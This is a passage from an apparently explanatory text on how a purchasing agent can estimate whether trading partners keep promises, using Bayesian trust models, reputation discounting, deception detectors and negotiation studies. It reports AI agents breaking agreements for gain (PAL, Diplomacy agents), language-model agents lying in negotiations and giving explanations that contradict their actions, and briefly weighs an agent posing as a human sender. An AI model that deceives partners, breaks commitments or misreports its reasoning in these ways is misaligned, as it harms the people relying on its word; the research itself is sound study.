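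Real hauliers also differ in how much temptation they can resist. In the earlier calculation, the agent treated m as equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the temptation exceeded the external costs by 40. If the haulier kept its promise in that case, the agent can rule out values of m below 40. The chance that m is at least 70 then rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the agent has more reason to trust the haulier with a larger temptation but is still far from certain that it would keep its promise.

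### Reasoning back from actions to goals

A planning program starts with a goal and works out which action serves it best. Inverse planning works backwards from an action somebody took to the goals and beliefs that would have made it a sensible choice. The calculation with two types of haulier is a very simple example, because it specifies what each type would do and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the haulier's type from what it did.

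Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated player on this principle and called it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus a share of everyone else's:

value of an action = own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that this player is also a reciprocator)

The player therefore helps others only to the extent that it believes they follow the same rule. It infers their motives from their choices. At the start, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each being a reciprocator and divides the remaining probability among other types, such as a selfish player or an altruist who values everyone's payoff equally.

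The same action can lead to different conclusions depending on what came before it. In one example, Alice can keep her money or pay 1 to give Bob 3. If she keeps it at their first meeting, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it just after he refused to give her anything, her motive is ambiguous, because a reciprocator would have refused too. If she gives despite his refusal, he infers that she is altruistic.

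The purchasing agent should therefore log the shop's conduct as well as the haulier's. Suppose the shop cancels at an hour's notice one week and the haulier doesn't turn up the next. An agent that assumes every haulier is either dutiful or opportunistic would count this as opportunism, but the haulier may have been retaliating. Kalia, Ajmeri and colleagues (2014) report in *A Model of Trust, Moods, and Emotions in Multiagent Systems* that a party's prior mood and trust affect whether it keeps its commitments. If the shop has started paying its bills late, the haulier may be less reliable than its old record suggests.

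Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their player in simulations where every decision had different costs, benefits and options. It often identified selfish players within a few interactions, but took longer to distinguish altruists from reciprocators, because both start by cooperating. When successful types could spread through a population of ten, reciprocators became the most common type if each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, they outcompeted selfish players as long as players took an unintended action less than 30% of the time.

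One reason for this tolerance is that a lapse does less damage to an established partner. The last row of the table shows the same effect. A haulier that has kept three tempted promises and broken one still has a p of 0.94, while one that broke its only tempted promise has a p of 0.17.

The simulations included no people or firms, and the reciprocators' priors covered every type of player in the tournament. An agent in a real market can't be sure that its list of types is complete. If the haulier's actual motive is missing from the list, the agent will favour whichever listed type fits best, and after enough observations it may become very confident in that wrong answer.

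An agent inferring its partner's motives could easily leave out concern for reputation. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) includes this motive in a model of how people interpret choices in "Split or Steal", a game from British television. Two players each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of, say, $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk in front of an audience and may promise each other to split.

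Splitting never earns a player more than stealing, so a player who splits must have a motive other than money. The model allows for a preference for equal outcomes and a wish to look good. It uses the player's choice to infer how much weight they give to money and to each of these motives, then predicts how they will feel about the result. Houlihan and colleagues compared its predictions for 20 emotions with those of people recruited online. The model matched them closely, and a version without the social motives could not account for people's predictions. The comparison tested whether the model reasons as observers do, but not whether the model or the observers were right about the players.

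The difference between these motives matters when nobody else would hear that the haulier had broken a promise. Suppose the agent splits the 0.6 probability it gave to the haulier being dutiful into 0.3 that it cares about keeping its word and 0.3 that it cares about being seen to keep it. A haulier of the second kind behaves like an opportunist in private. Suppose also that the haulier has kept one promise it was tempted to break.

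| The promise it kept | p for the next tempted promise, if made in private |
|---|---|
| Public, on the freight exchange | 0.50 |
| Private | 0.78 |

A promise kept in public fits either motive, so it is weaker evidence about what the haulier will do when only the shop would find out about a breach. For each promise, the agent should log who would have known if the haulier had broken it.

### Reports from other customers

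If the shop has dealt with a haulier only once or twice, other customers may know more about it, but the shop should treat their reports more cautiously than its own log.

In the beta method, the agent can simply add other customers' counts to its own. This gives a careless or dishonest witness as much influence as a careful one, so Jøsang and Ismail discount each report by the witness's own record. Suppose a witness has a record of a good outcomes and b bad ones, and reports r kept promises and s broken ones. The r kept promises then count as

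2ar / ((b + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2a),

and the broken ones are scaled down in the same proportion.

Suppose the agent has seen the haulier keep eight promises and break two, so p is 0.75. Another shop then reports that the haulier kept all of its 20 promises. Taken at face value, this report would raise p to 0.91. If the shop's own record is three good outcomes and three bad ones, the 20 promises count as about one, and p rises to 0.77. If its record is eight good outcomes and no bad ones, they count as about 5.3, and p rises to 0.83.

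In the rating centre that Jøsang and Ismail describe, members rate one another's conduct in transactions, and the centre uses those ratings to discount what each member reports. But a shop that always pays its bills may still write overly generous references. TRAVOS, a method designed for agents with inaccurate sources, instead weights a witness by the accuracy of its earlier reports. The agent looks at past cases where the witness gave a similar opinion of a partner and checks how that partner then treated the agent. If five of the ten hauliers that the witness called excellent let the shop down, the witness's next glowing report should hardly change p. This method requires a history with the witness, which a new customer of the exchange won't have.

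Adding reports also assumes that they are independent. If three shops all heard from one driver about the same missed collection, the agent should count one broken promise rather than three.

Witnesses may have reasons not to be frank. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a study in which eBay ratings were almost always positive and the ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other were highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. Suppose customers on the freight exchange leave good ratings after 99% of kept promises and, because they fear retaliation, after 60% of broken ones, and leave bad ratings after the rest. A good rating is then only 1.65 times as likely after a kept promise as after a broken one, while a bad rating is 40 times as likely after a broken promise as after a kept one. Under these assumptions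 the agent should give far more weight to the few complaints than to the average score, though it should check that they don't come from a competing haulier.

Errors in the record of a partner's behaviour can do more harm than errors in the behaviour itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also ran simulations in which players met only once and judged one another by what they had seen others do. Cooperation survived even when players took unintended actions more than 20% of the time, but selfish players took over when players misperceived others' actions 7.5% of the time or more. Unlike an unintended action, which everyone sees the same way, a misperception leaves players with different records of the same event.

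Most ratings omit what the haulier could have earned elsewhere, so they are of limited use for inferring its motives. The agent can ask other shops, for example, whether the haulier has ever turned down better-paid work to keep a booking with them. One well-documented case may be better evidence of its motives than many five-star ratings.

### New names and trust built up for one betrayal

A partner with a bad record can sometimes discard it by registering again under another name. Under the beta formula, a haulier that has broken all three of its promises has a p of 1/5, which rises to 1/2 when it re-registers. Jøsang and Ismail acknowledge the problem but assume that the market verifies its members and that nobody can change identity.

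Until a market can do that, an unknown name is weak evidence against its holder. Suppose that one in four new names on the freight exchange belongs to an opportunist escaping its record, and that 60% of the genuine newcomers are dutiful. The chance that a new name belongs to a dutiful haulier is then 0.45, and p for a tempted promise is 0.48 rather than 0.61. The lower estimate is unfair to honest newcomers, and the problem may grow as firms let programs deal with strangers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect organisations' agents to meet unknown counterparties more often, and list identity standards for agents among the gaps in the infrastructure that safeguards depend on.

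A partner can also build a good record in order to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had first built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious, and the sale fell through just before completion.

A count is easy to manipulate in this way. A hundred honest sales of cheap goods give a seller a p of 101/102, or 0.99. The Diplomacy agents that kept more than 99% of their contracts and broke the rest when breaking them gained the most would also have had excellent ratings. The calculation with two types is harder to manipulate. Cheating on a cheap item gains so little that both types would have made the hundred sales honestly, so p for a tempted promise stays at 0.61. Weighting outcomes by value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, gives some of the same protection.

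A patient cheat could even keep a few moderately tempting promises. The agent should therefore compare Friday's temptation with the largest one the haulier has resisted. A haulier that once passed up a gain of 40 has given little evidence about what it would do for 1,000. The agent should also give little weight to favourable ratings between partners that mostly trade with each other, however many there are.

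### Detecting insincere promises from messages

When a partner has no record of past behaviour, the agent can still examine the promise itself. Some partners already intend to break a promise when they make it, and researchers have used the game Diplomacy to study whether the offer reveals that intention. The game lets them compare what players promised with the moves that followed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the Diplomacy program Cicero, identifies the main technical difficulty as mapping messages to moves. It tackles this by converting sentences into a formal representation of their meaning, from which a program can work out what a player has said it will do.

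Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used this kind of conversion to look for offers that are too good to be true. Their method, CTRL-D, starts with a proposal in which one player asks another to make certain moves and promises moves in return. It then uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player to calculate three quantities:

- Bait is what the recipient would gain by going along with the proposal, if the proposer keeps its promise.
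- Switch is what the recipient would lose if it goes along and the proposer then breaks the promise.
- Edge is what a proposer that intends to break the promise would gain by getting the recipient to go along.

For the shop, the bait is 400 − 100 = 300, since relying on a haulier that comes is worth 300 more than using the backup. The switch is 400 − (−600) = 1,000. The edge depends on the terms of the deal. A haulier that takes another job earns the same from it whether or not the shop was relying on the promise, so the edge may be close to zero. If the shop has paid a non-refundable deposit of 150, the edge is 150. Bait and switch are large in almost any arrangement worth making, honest or not, so the edge is the most useful of the three for judging whether a promiser has a motive to deceive.

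CTRL-D uses a small neural network to combine these quantities with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on games in which human players had marked their own lies. In a test on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies, CTRL-D flagged 20, and 19 of those were lies. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were lies, was therefore 95%, but its recall, the share of lies that it caught, was only 24%.

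They compared this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. When the researchers asked it directly whether each message was deceptive, it flagged 45.5% of them. It caught 55% of the lies, but fewer than one in ten flagged messages was a lie. Much larger models are now available, so this result is weak evidence of how well language models can detect lies today. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents playing a game with hidden traitors, gives a reason to be careful with newer models too. It cites earlier findings that models built for reasoning are often good at producing deception but worse at detecting it.

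On a much larger collection of games between people and Cicero, the precision of CTRL-D fell to 73%. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so reviewers compared senders' promises with their later moves. This method can't distinguish a lie from a sincere promise that the player later abandoned.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposal that it could analyse. They were things like false excuses or insincere declarations of loyalty. When the researchers corrected the formal versions of the other 20 by hand, recall rose only to 30%. Such a method could analyse a haulier's message like "we'll collect by five if you pay the deposit today", but not one like "you know you can always count on us".

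The purchasing agent therefore has good reason to lower p when such a detector flags a message, but little reason to raise it when the detector doesn't. In the first test, 8% of all messages were lies, as were 6% of the messages that CTRL-D did not flag. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language model agents in a conquest game, finds deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations by its reference agents and 31.2% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its researchers identified these messages from the agents' internal reasoning. The purchasing agent probably can't use this method, because another firm is unlikely to share its agent's reasoning.

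Even a perfect lie detector would miss a haulier that makes a sincere promise on Tuesday and accepts a better offer on Thursday. Wongkamjan and colleagues intend their flags to make people stop and question a suspicious proposal, and the agent can use them the same way. If the haulier's message looks like bait, the agent can ask for a booking number or refuse to pay the deposit until the lorry arrives. Either precaution removes the haulier's advantage, whether or not it was lying.

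## Predicting whether people will keep agreements with a machine

When the purchasing agent first deals with a haulier, it has no record of how reliably the dispatcher keeps promises, but it can start from how other people have behaved in similar situations. Researchers have built agents that do this and tested them in a board game where people and programs make non-binding agreements.

### Agreements in Colored Trails

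The game is called Colored Trails. In the version that Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, used, two players each start eight steps from a goal square with 24 coloured chips. As in CT-Bench, each square they enter costs a chip of the same colour. Every round has the following phases:

- In the negotiation phase, one player proposes an exchange of chips and the other accepts or rejects it. A player who rejects an offer can make a counter-offer.
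- In the transfer phase, both players decide at the same time what to send. They can send everything they promised, part of it, nothing at all, or more than they promised.
- In the movement phase, each player can move one step towards the goal.

The game ends when a player reaches the goal or goes three rounds without moving. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and loses 10 for each square short of the goal. On one type of board, each player lacks chips that the other has. On another type, one player can reach the goal alone and the other needs help.

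Haim and colleagues measured how far a player kept an agreement by comparing what its partner received with what it had been due:

reliability = (partner's score with the chips sent) / (partner's score with the chips promised)

If the promised chips would have brought the partner's score to 180 and the chips that arrive bring it to 90, reliability is 0.5. Reliability measures the share of the promised value that arrives, rather than the probability that a promise is kept, so the purchasing agent can't use it directly as p. An average of 0.6 might come from a haulier that takes 60% of every load, or from one that takes the whole load on six Fridays in ten. If the shop needs the whole bay cleared, p is zero for the first haulier and 0.6 for the second.

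### How PAL used its predictions

Haim and colleagues built an agent called PAL (Personality Adaptive Learning) and trained it on 398 games played in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. In 222 of these, people played against PURB, an earlier agent with hand-written rules. Another 112 were games between people in the United States and Israel. In the remaining 64, people in Lebanon played against a version of PURB that the researchers had made much less reliable. The researchers added these games because people in Lebanon had varied little in how far they kept agreements, which made it hard to predict how they would respond to a partner that behaved differently.

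PAL's neural networks estimated the chance that a person would accept an offer, which chips the person would then send, and whether a player would reach the goal. Their inputs described the state of the game and each player's conduct:

- the player's current score
- its reliability in the previous round, and a running average over earlier rounds
- the generosity of its offer, meaning the number of chips it offered minus the number it asked for
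- whether it was making the offer or responding to one
- how many rounds it had gone without moving

A running average can react quickly to a broken promise. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues gave the latest agreement a weight of 0.7 and the earlier average a weight of 0.3. A player who starts at 1 and then delivers nothing falls to 0.3, but rises to 0.79 after keeping the next agreement in full. Putting so much weight on the latest agreement suits a game that lasts a few rounds, but it would make the shop far too forgiving of a haulier it has used for years.

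PAL fed these estimates into an influence diagram, which is a chart of the decisions, uncertain events and payoffs in a problem. The diagram covered two rounds. Starting from the later one and working backwards, PAL calculated the expected score from each action it could take:

expected score = Σ (chance that the person sends a given set of chips × PAL's best score afterwards)

Suppose PAL estimates a 50% chance that the person sends everything, a 20% chance that they send only part and a 30% chance that they send nothing, and that these outcomes are worth 180, 90 and 60 points. The agreement is then worth 90 + 18 + 18 = 126 points on average. The shop could extend its own calculation in this way if a haulier sometimes collects only half the load.

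The researchers tested PAL on 157 students, who each played it once.

| | PAL's score | People's score | PAL's reliability | People's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.9 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| United States | 192.6 | 75.8 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Israel | 152.8 | 97.9 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

PAL scored higher than people in all three countries, partly by breaking its own promises. In one game in Lebanon, both sides kept a first agreement to swap two chips each. The next agreement promised PAL the chips it needed to reach the goal. The person sent them, but PAL sent nothing. PAL had learned to keep few agreements once it no longer needed its partner, and even fewer when keeping them would let the person reach the goal. This works in a single game with a stranger, but a shop that did the same would soon have no hauliers willing to work with it. The scores also reflect how well PAL bargained,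 so they are only indirect evidence that its predictions were accurate.

People behaved almost the opposite way. In all three countries they were most reliable when they could reach the goal alone and PAL depended on them, with averages from 0.55 in Israel to 0.82 in Lebanon. An agent that considered only how much the person needed its help would have predicted the reverse. Haim and colleagues attribute the result to reciprocity, because PAL kept more of its agreements when it was the dependent player. These people also gave up little by keeping a promise, since a spare chip was worth only 5 points to them once they could reach the goal.

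### Agents that expected nobody to keep an agreement

Before PAL, researchers tried to derive an agent's strategy from game theory alone, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews these attempts. In the subgame perfect equilibrium of Colored Trails, players don't keep their agreements, because sending chips leaves the sender worse off, nothing enforces the promise, and each player chooses what to send before seeing what the other has sent. An agent that follows the equilibrium in effect sets p to zero for every unenforceable promise.

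In preliminary experiments with people, such agents usually failed to reach the goal. People in the PAL experiment delivered between 50% and 70% of the value they had promised, so an agent that assumes they will deliver nothing misses useful exchanges. If it also sends nothing itself, its partners have little reason to keep sending chips. On boards where both players need help, it cannot reach the goal without those chips.

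An equilibrium agent did outscore people in the United States, Israel and China in a related game, where it played a customer choosing between two competing service providers. The players made contracts and could later break them. Kraus suggests that competition made the providers more willing to accept the agent's demanding offers. She also thinks the agent benefited from being able to make several offers rather than one.

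The equilibrium agent did worse than people in the provider's role. It predicted that customers would reach a goal whenever they had the chips to do so, but human customers often didn't, even though reaching it would have earned them a large bonus. A revised agent avoided risk and assigned a probability to the customer failing to reach the goal, based on how often customers had failed in each country. It outscored people in all three countries.

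The purchasing agent should also allow for mistakes. A dispatcher may have a free lorry, a good reason to send it and the intention to do so, but still enter the wrong date. The agent should account for such mistakes when it estimates the chance that the partner is able to keep the commitment. It should estimate how often they happen from past bookings, rather than assume that people always do what serves them best.

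### Moving a learned model to a new setting

Each Colored Trails game took 70 to 80 minutes, including instruction, so collecting data from even a few hundred games took a lot of time. The model learned from these data also depends on the details of the setting. Kraus reports that her group could adjust one learned agent to similar games without new data, but that a completely new setting required a lot of work.

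Sometimes a change of interface was enough to make an agent perform worse. KBagent had negotiated well with people who chose their offers from menus, but it scored poorly when researchers added a module that translated free text, without changing the agent's strategy. People who typed their messages settled one issue at a time, while KBagent kept proposing complete deals. Its successor, NegoChat, used data from Israel and Egypt, and adapting it to another culture took a lot of time and effort.

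For the shop, a model trained on students trading chips could suggest which facts to log, such as recent reliability, the generosity of the offer and which side depends on the other, but its numbers would be a poor starting point for predicting what hauliers will do. If a haulier moves its bookings from a web form to a chat service, the agent should check whether a reply like "yes, probably fine" is as firm a commitment as clicking the old confirmation button. Otherwise it may record a tentative reply as a promise.

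### What a national average can tell the agent

The agent might try to fill the gap with figures for the partner's country. The study of prediction models by Haim, Gal and colleagues gives this some support. Models trained on one country's games generally predicted behaviour as well as or better than models trained on games from all three countries, and the most useful inputs differed from country to country.

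The averages are less stable than they look. In *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, Gal, Kraus and colleagues had tested PURB on 209 students in Lebanon and the United States, and their results can be compared with those for PAL.

| Average reliability of people | Lebanon | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Playing against PURB | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| In the games used to train PAL | 0.67 | 0.29 |
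| Playing against PAL | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Students in Lebanon were more reliable each time, but the gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.38. The first two rows overlap because the training games included some against PURB. Other training games were against different opponents, one of them deliberately unreliable, and people's reliability seems to depend heavily on how their partner treats them.

Reliability also depends on the situation. Among American students playing PURB, average reliability was 0.78 for those who could reach the goal alone and 0.51 for those who needed help. This difference of 0.27 is as large as the difference between the two countries, so an agent that knew only a student's country would have missed an equally important fact.

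The participants were also students in and around a few cities, such as Beirut and Boston. Gal and colleagues paid them a flat sum whatever they scored, so breaking a promise earned them points but no extra money. They say they aimed to test an adaptive agent, not to compare cultures. There is little reason to think the same figures describe a dispatcher at a haulage company in Lebanon or the United States.

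An agent can treat individuals unfairly even when it uses an accurate group average. Suppose it starts each new partner at the average rate at which their group keeps promises, and gives this as much weight as four observed promises. One haulier comes from a group with an average of 0.6 and another from a group with an average of 0.8. If each then keeps three promises out of four, the agent's estimate is 0.675 for the first and 0.775 for the second, although their own records are the same.

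- For the first haulier, p = (2.4 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.675.
- For the second, p = (3.2 + 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.775.

The agent relies on the second haulier but books a backup instead of using the first, although their records are identical. It may also never discover that an estimate is wrong. If a haulier starts at 0.6, below the shop's threshold of 0.7, the agent doesn't use it and so gets no evidence that could raise the estimate. Two kept promises would bring it to 0.73.

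The shop can avoid this problem by giving every new haulier a couple of small jobs, where a failure would do little harm. These jobs would mostly test ability, so the agent should also ask about contract terms, other bookings and earlier customers, which all provide information about that particular haulier.

PURB had no information about its partners' countries, but it adapted to what each person did, keeping 98% of the promised value in Lebanon and 62% in the United States. However, it sorted partners into broad bands of reliability and overestimated how reliable people in Lebanon were. They took advantage of its trust and outscored it by 180 to 159.

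### Whether people feel bound to a machine

The researchers told the students who played PAL and PURB that they were playing other people, and the students believed it. Their behaviour is therefore evidence of how people treat promises to someone they think is human. A dispatcher who knows that the shop's bookings come from a program may be more willing to break an agreement with the program.

In a review of research on mixed groups, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*) suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. That would hurt the shop, because the dispatcher would count on the agent to pay on time and forgive a late lorry, but have few qualms about cancelling on it.

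To separate what a partner was from what participants believed it to be, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot, and gave them true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants were told they were playing a bot. The bots' strategy was evidently good enough, so being told this must have changed how people responded to it.

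Yasseri and colleagues also review contrary evidence from many studies in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to what they knew were computers. Whether someone treats a machine as a partner probably depends on the task, the machine and the stakes.

Experiments with a version of the video game Snake show that the evidence is mixed. In *Investing in commitment* (2018), participants collected apples with a partner in rounds that became steadily more boring, and pressed a button when they wanted to stop. Powell and Michael explain that the researchers varied the partner's apparent effort by having participants watch the partner unlock each round with either a short, easy captcha or a long, difficult one. Participants kept playing longer after the difficult ones. The partner was really an algorithm, and the effect did not appear when participants knew this.

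Szekely, Powell and colleagues then told participants that they were connected over the internet to a humanoid robot, and again found that people persisted for longer when their partner seemed to have made an effort. So people may respond to effort from a robot with a body but not from an algorithm. That explanation is plausible, but neither study compared a robot with an algorithm, and other differences between the studies could also explain the different results.

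Both studies measured how long people stayed in a dull game. Nobody had promised to stay, and the only temptation to leave was boredom. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured cooperation, which also isn't the same as keeping a promise. Powell and Michael suggest that making a promise to a robot could by itself lead a person to feel more committed, but they don't test this. An experiment like Vanberg's, but with some participants making their promise to a person and others to a program, would be much more useful to the purchasing agent.

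Until there is better evidence, the agent can work out how much the answer would matter. Earlier it assumed that m, which measures how bad a haulier would feel about breaking an agreement, lay anywhere from 0 to 100, and that a tempted haulier would keep the agreement only if m was at least 40. If people feel only half as bad about letting down a program, m lies between 0 and 50.

| | m from 0 to 100 | m from 0 to 50 |
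|---|---|---|
| Chance that m is at least 40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| p if a better offer arrives | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| p if there is a 30% chance of a better offer | 0.84 | 0.72 |

On Tuesday, before the agent knows about any rival offer, p is still just above the threshold of 0.7. The halving is only an assumption, but it shows that a weaker sense of obligation matters most when temptation is high. The external costs don't change, since a penalty of 200 costs the haulier the same whether a person or a machine sent the booking. An agent that deals with people should therefore rely more on contract terms and future business than a human buyer would need to.

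The agent may also be able to restore some of the lost obligation by making clear who would lose out if the haulier broke the agreement. The agent negotiates the booking, but the haulier's promise is to the shop. A truthful message such as "Maria will be waiting at the bay from noon" gives the dispatcher a person to think of. Pretending that Maria wrote the message might work even better, judging by the bots that lost their advantage when people learned they were bots. But if the dispatcher found out, the haulier would have good reason to distrust the shop's next message.

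### Gaze, hesitation and tone of voice

A robot that works beside a person can observe much more than a purchasing agent can by reading messages. Michael and Salice describe a study in which each player in a pair could settle for a small prize alone or try for a large one that required both players. Four-year-old children were far more likely to try for the large prize after eye contact with the other player. Michael and Salice also cite researchers who identified bodily cues associated with trust between two people and designed robots to recognise those cues.

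These cues may show that someone is ready to cooperate now, but they are weaker evidence about what the person will do later, after a better offer. They can also be hard to measure. Powell and Michael consider pupil size, which increases with mental effort, but point out that it also responds to changes in light. They think movement is more practical, because software can already track posture and the path and speed of people's hands on video. They also suggest checking whether a person's expressions still follow the progress of the task. Someone who doesn't react when a shared job goes wrong may have stopped paying attention.

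Hesitation is harder to interpret, because a pause before "yes" may come from doubt or from care. Suppose the agent telephones a dispatcher for whom p is 0.75, and she pauses before agreeing. To interpret the pause, the agent needs to know how often people pause before promises they keep and how often they pause before promises they break.

| Pauses before kept promises | Pauses before broken promises | p after a pause |
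|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.82 |

The last row would apply if reliable dispatchers pause because they are checking the schedule. A small change in these rates moves p across the threshold, and the agent has no good figures for them. The rates may also vary with language, disability, a bad telephone line or discomfort at talking to a machine. An agent that treated every pause as a bad sign would penalise people for reasons unrelated to their reliability.

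Words can be ambiguous too. One negotiating agent in Kraus's survey responded to each threat by raising its estimate that the person would walk out, which seems sensible. Generous offers are harder to interpret. American students' opening offers would have given PURB 138 points on average, compared with 99 in Lebanon, but the Americans later delivered a smaller share of what they promised than the Lebanese students did. Gal and colleagues suggest that the Americans may have offered more because they didn't intend to deliver all of it.

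As with a suspicious message, the agent can respond to a cue by asking a question. If the dispatcher hesitates, it can ask whether she has a particular lorry in mind, and then check her answer.

### Promises that people make to AI systems

A machine may also have its own stake in a person's promise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published commitments about preserving its models. Suppose a developer promises a language model that it will keep a copy of the model after withdrawing it from service. The model could try to estimate p in the same way as the shop, but nearly every term would be harder to determine.

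The developer might have little temptation to break the promise, since storage is cheap, although the temptation could grow if the developer ran short of money or came to see the copy as a security risk. The model can't sue, so the penalty is close to zero unless a law or a contract with someone else provides one. A retired model also has no further work to withhold. The developer may still care how later models, its staff and the public would judge it, but only if they would find out if it broke the promise. Its own reluctance to break a promise to a machine is as uncertain as the dispatcher's.

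The model also can't easily collect evidence. A shop can check the loading bay on Friday evening, but a model that has been switched off can't check whether a copy exists. While it is running, it can confirm only that nobody has deleted it yet. If it keeps no memory between conversations, it can't build a log of kept and broken promises. Its information about the developer's record comes from its training data and the text it is given, both of which the developer heavily influences.

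A model may not be able to tell who is making a promise, because anyone can type that they work for the developer and guarantee that the model will be preserved. Such a guarantee may come from someone without the authority to make it, as did the unauthorised favours that agents offered on their employers' behalf.

A public commitment is better evidence than a private message, because other people can hold the developer to it. An outside auditor could confirm each year that the copies exist and publish the result, so that breaking the promise would damage the developer's reputation. The model would still need someone to show it the audit, and would have few ways to tell a real report from one a tester had written. It has no particular reason to think the developer will break its word, but its estimate would stay close to what it assumed at the start.

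## Predicting whether language model agents will keep agreements

Suppose the haulier replaces its dispatcher with a language model agent, a program that uses a large language model to read booking messages, write replies and decide where each lorry goes. The new program confirms Friday's collection in the same words the dispatcher used. The purchasing agent must now estimate p for a partner that may feel no guilt and whose behaviour the haulier can change by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

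### Whether a machine can commit itself

Some people would object that this partner can't be committed to anything, for reasons that Michael and Salice set out. Keeping a commitment means resisting a tempting alternative, but a machine always takes the option that its program ranks highest. If the program ranks a better-paid job above the shop's load, the machine takes the job. A programmer could rank keeping promises above everything else, but then the machine would seem to act because of its programming rather than because it had promised.

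Michael and Salice leave open whether a robot can really commit itself, and ask whether people and robots can deal with each other as if it could. People already treat some animals and devices this way. In one example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying his living room, his dog bounds over, and he feels he ought to play fetch. In another, Frank is relying on his phone for the address of a party, and when the battery dies he is as angry as if a friend had let him down. Michael and Salice also suggest that a robot could have a state that works like guilt, making it less likely to break commitments, whether or not it feels anything.

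The purchasing agent's question is narrower. It needs to know whether having promised makes the partner more likely to come:

effect of the promise = (chance that it comes after promising) − (chance that it comes in the same situation without promising)

A program that keeps promises only because someone programmed it to could still show a large effect, and the shop could plan accordingly.

For a machine, motivation can mean a disposition to do what it said it would do, even when another option scores better. Training gives the model some general disposition like this, and the haulier's instructions can strengthen it ("keep every confirmed booking") or override it ("earn as much as possible from each lorry").

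The haulier's interests affect the agent only through the agent's training and instructions. In the earlier calculation, a haulier with an m of 40 would turn down the other customer's offer, partly to avoid losing the shop's future business. An agent instructed to maximise this week's takings might ignore that future business, and would then need an m of 200 to turn down the offer.

### Announcements that the models had not chosen

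*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether nine language models would stick to an announced action. Each model played six games with known payoffs, one round at a time. The researchers assigned it an announcement, such as that it would catch two fish from a shared lake, and told it what the other players had announced. Then they asked what it would actually do, with no penalty for breaking its announcement.

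The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

An agent that ignored its own announcement would depart from it in half of the scenarios with two options and five-sixths of those with six, because the researchers paired every possible announcement with every situation. Three of the games offered two options and three offered six, so the agent's average rate would be 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's overall rate. In groups of three, GPT-5-mini matched the expected rate in each of the six games, so its announcement seems to have had no effect on its choices. The average for all nine models was only about 10 percentage points lower, which suggests that announcements had little effect on most of them.

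Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures. About half never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.1 gave 27% of Qwen3-235B's explanations the highest rating for awareness, which covered statements such as that its choice was private or that others might also deviate.

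The prompt called for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the announcement without mentioning it. Explanations can also be misleading. In one published example, Qwen3-30B generated an argument for keeping its commitment to catch no fish, but its recorded action was to catch five.

### Four kinds of departure

Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt anybody. Shi and colleagues therefore classified each departure by whether the agent gained from it and what it did to the group. Their game Weakest Link can illustrate all four classes. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

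payoff = 3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort).

The lowest effort is also the measure of how well the group does. Suppose the other players do what they announced, and the lowest effort among them is 3.

| Announced | Played | Agent's payoff | Lowest effort | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Announcement kept |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Win-win |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 3 | Altruistic |
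| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Sabotaging |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 3 | Announcement kept |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Selfish |

An agent that announces 2 and plays 3 raises both its own payoff, from 2 to 3, and the group's lowest effort, so the departure is win-win. If it plays 5 instead, the group does just as well but the agent wastes effort, so the departure is altruistic. Playing 0 is worse for everyone. An agent that announces 5 and plays 2 gains 3 but lowers the group's result, so the departure is selfish.

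When a win-win departure was possible, the models made one in 72.9% of scenarios. The rate was 38.4% for selfish departures, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. To estimate how often such models would let a partner down for their own gain, the selfish rate is a better guide than the 56.6% figure.

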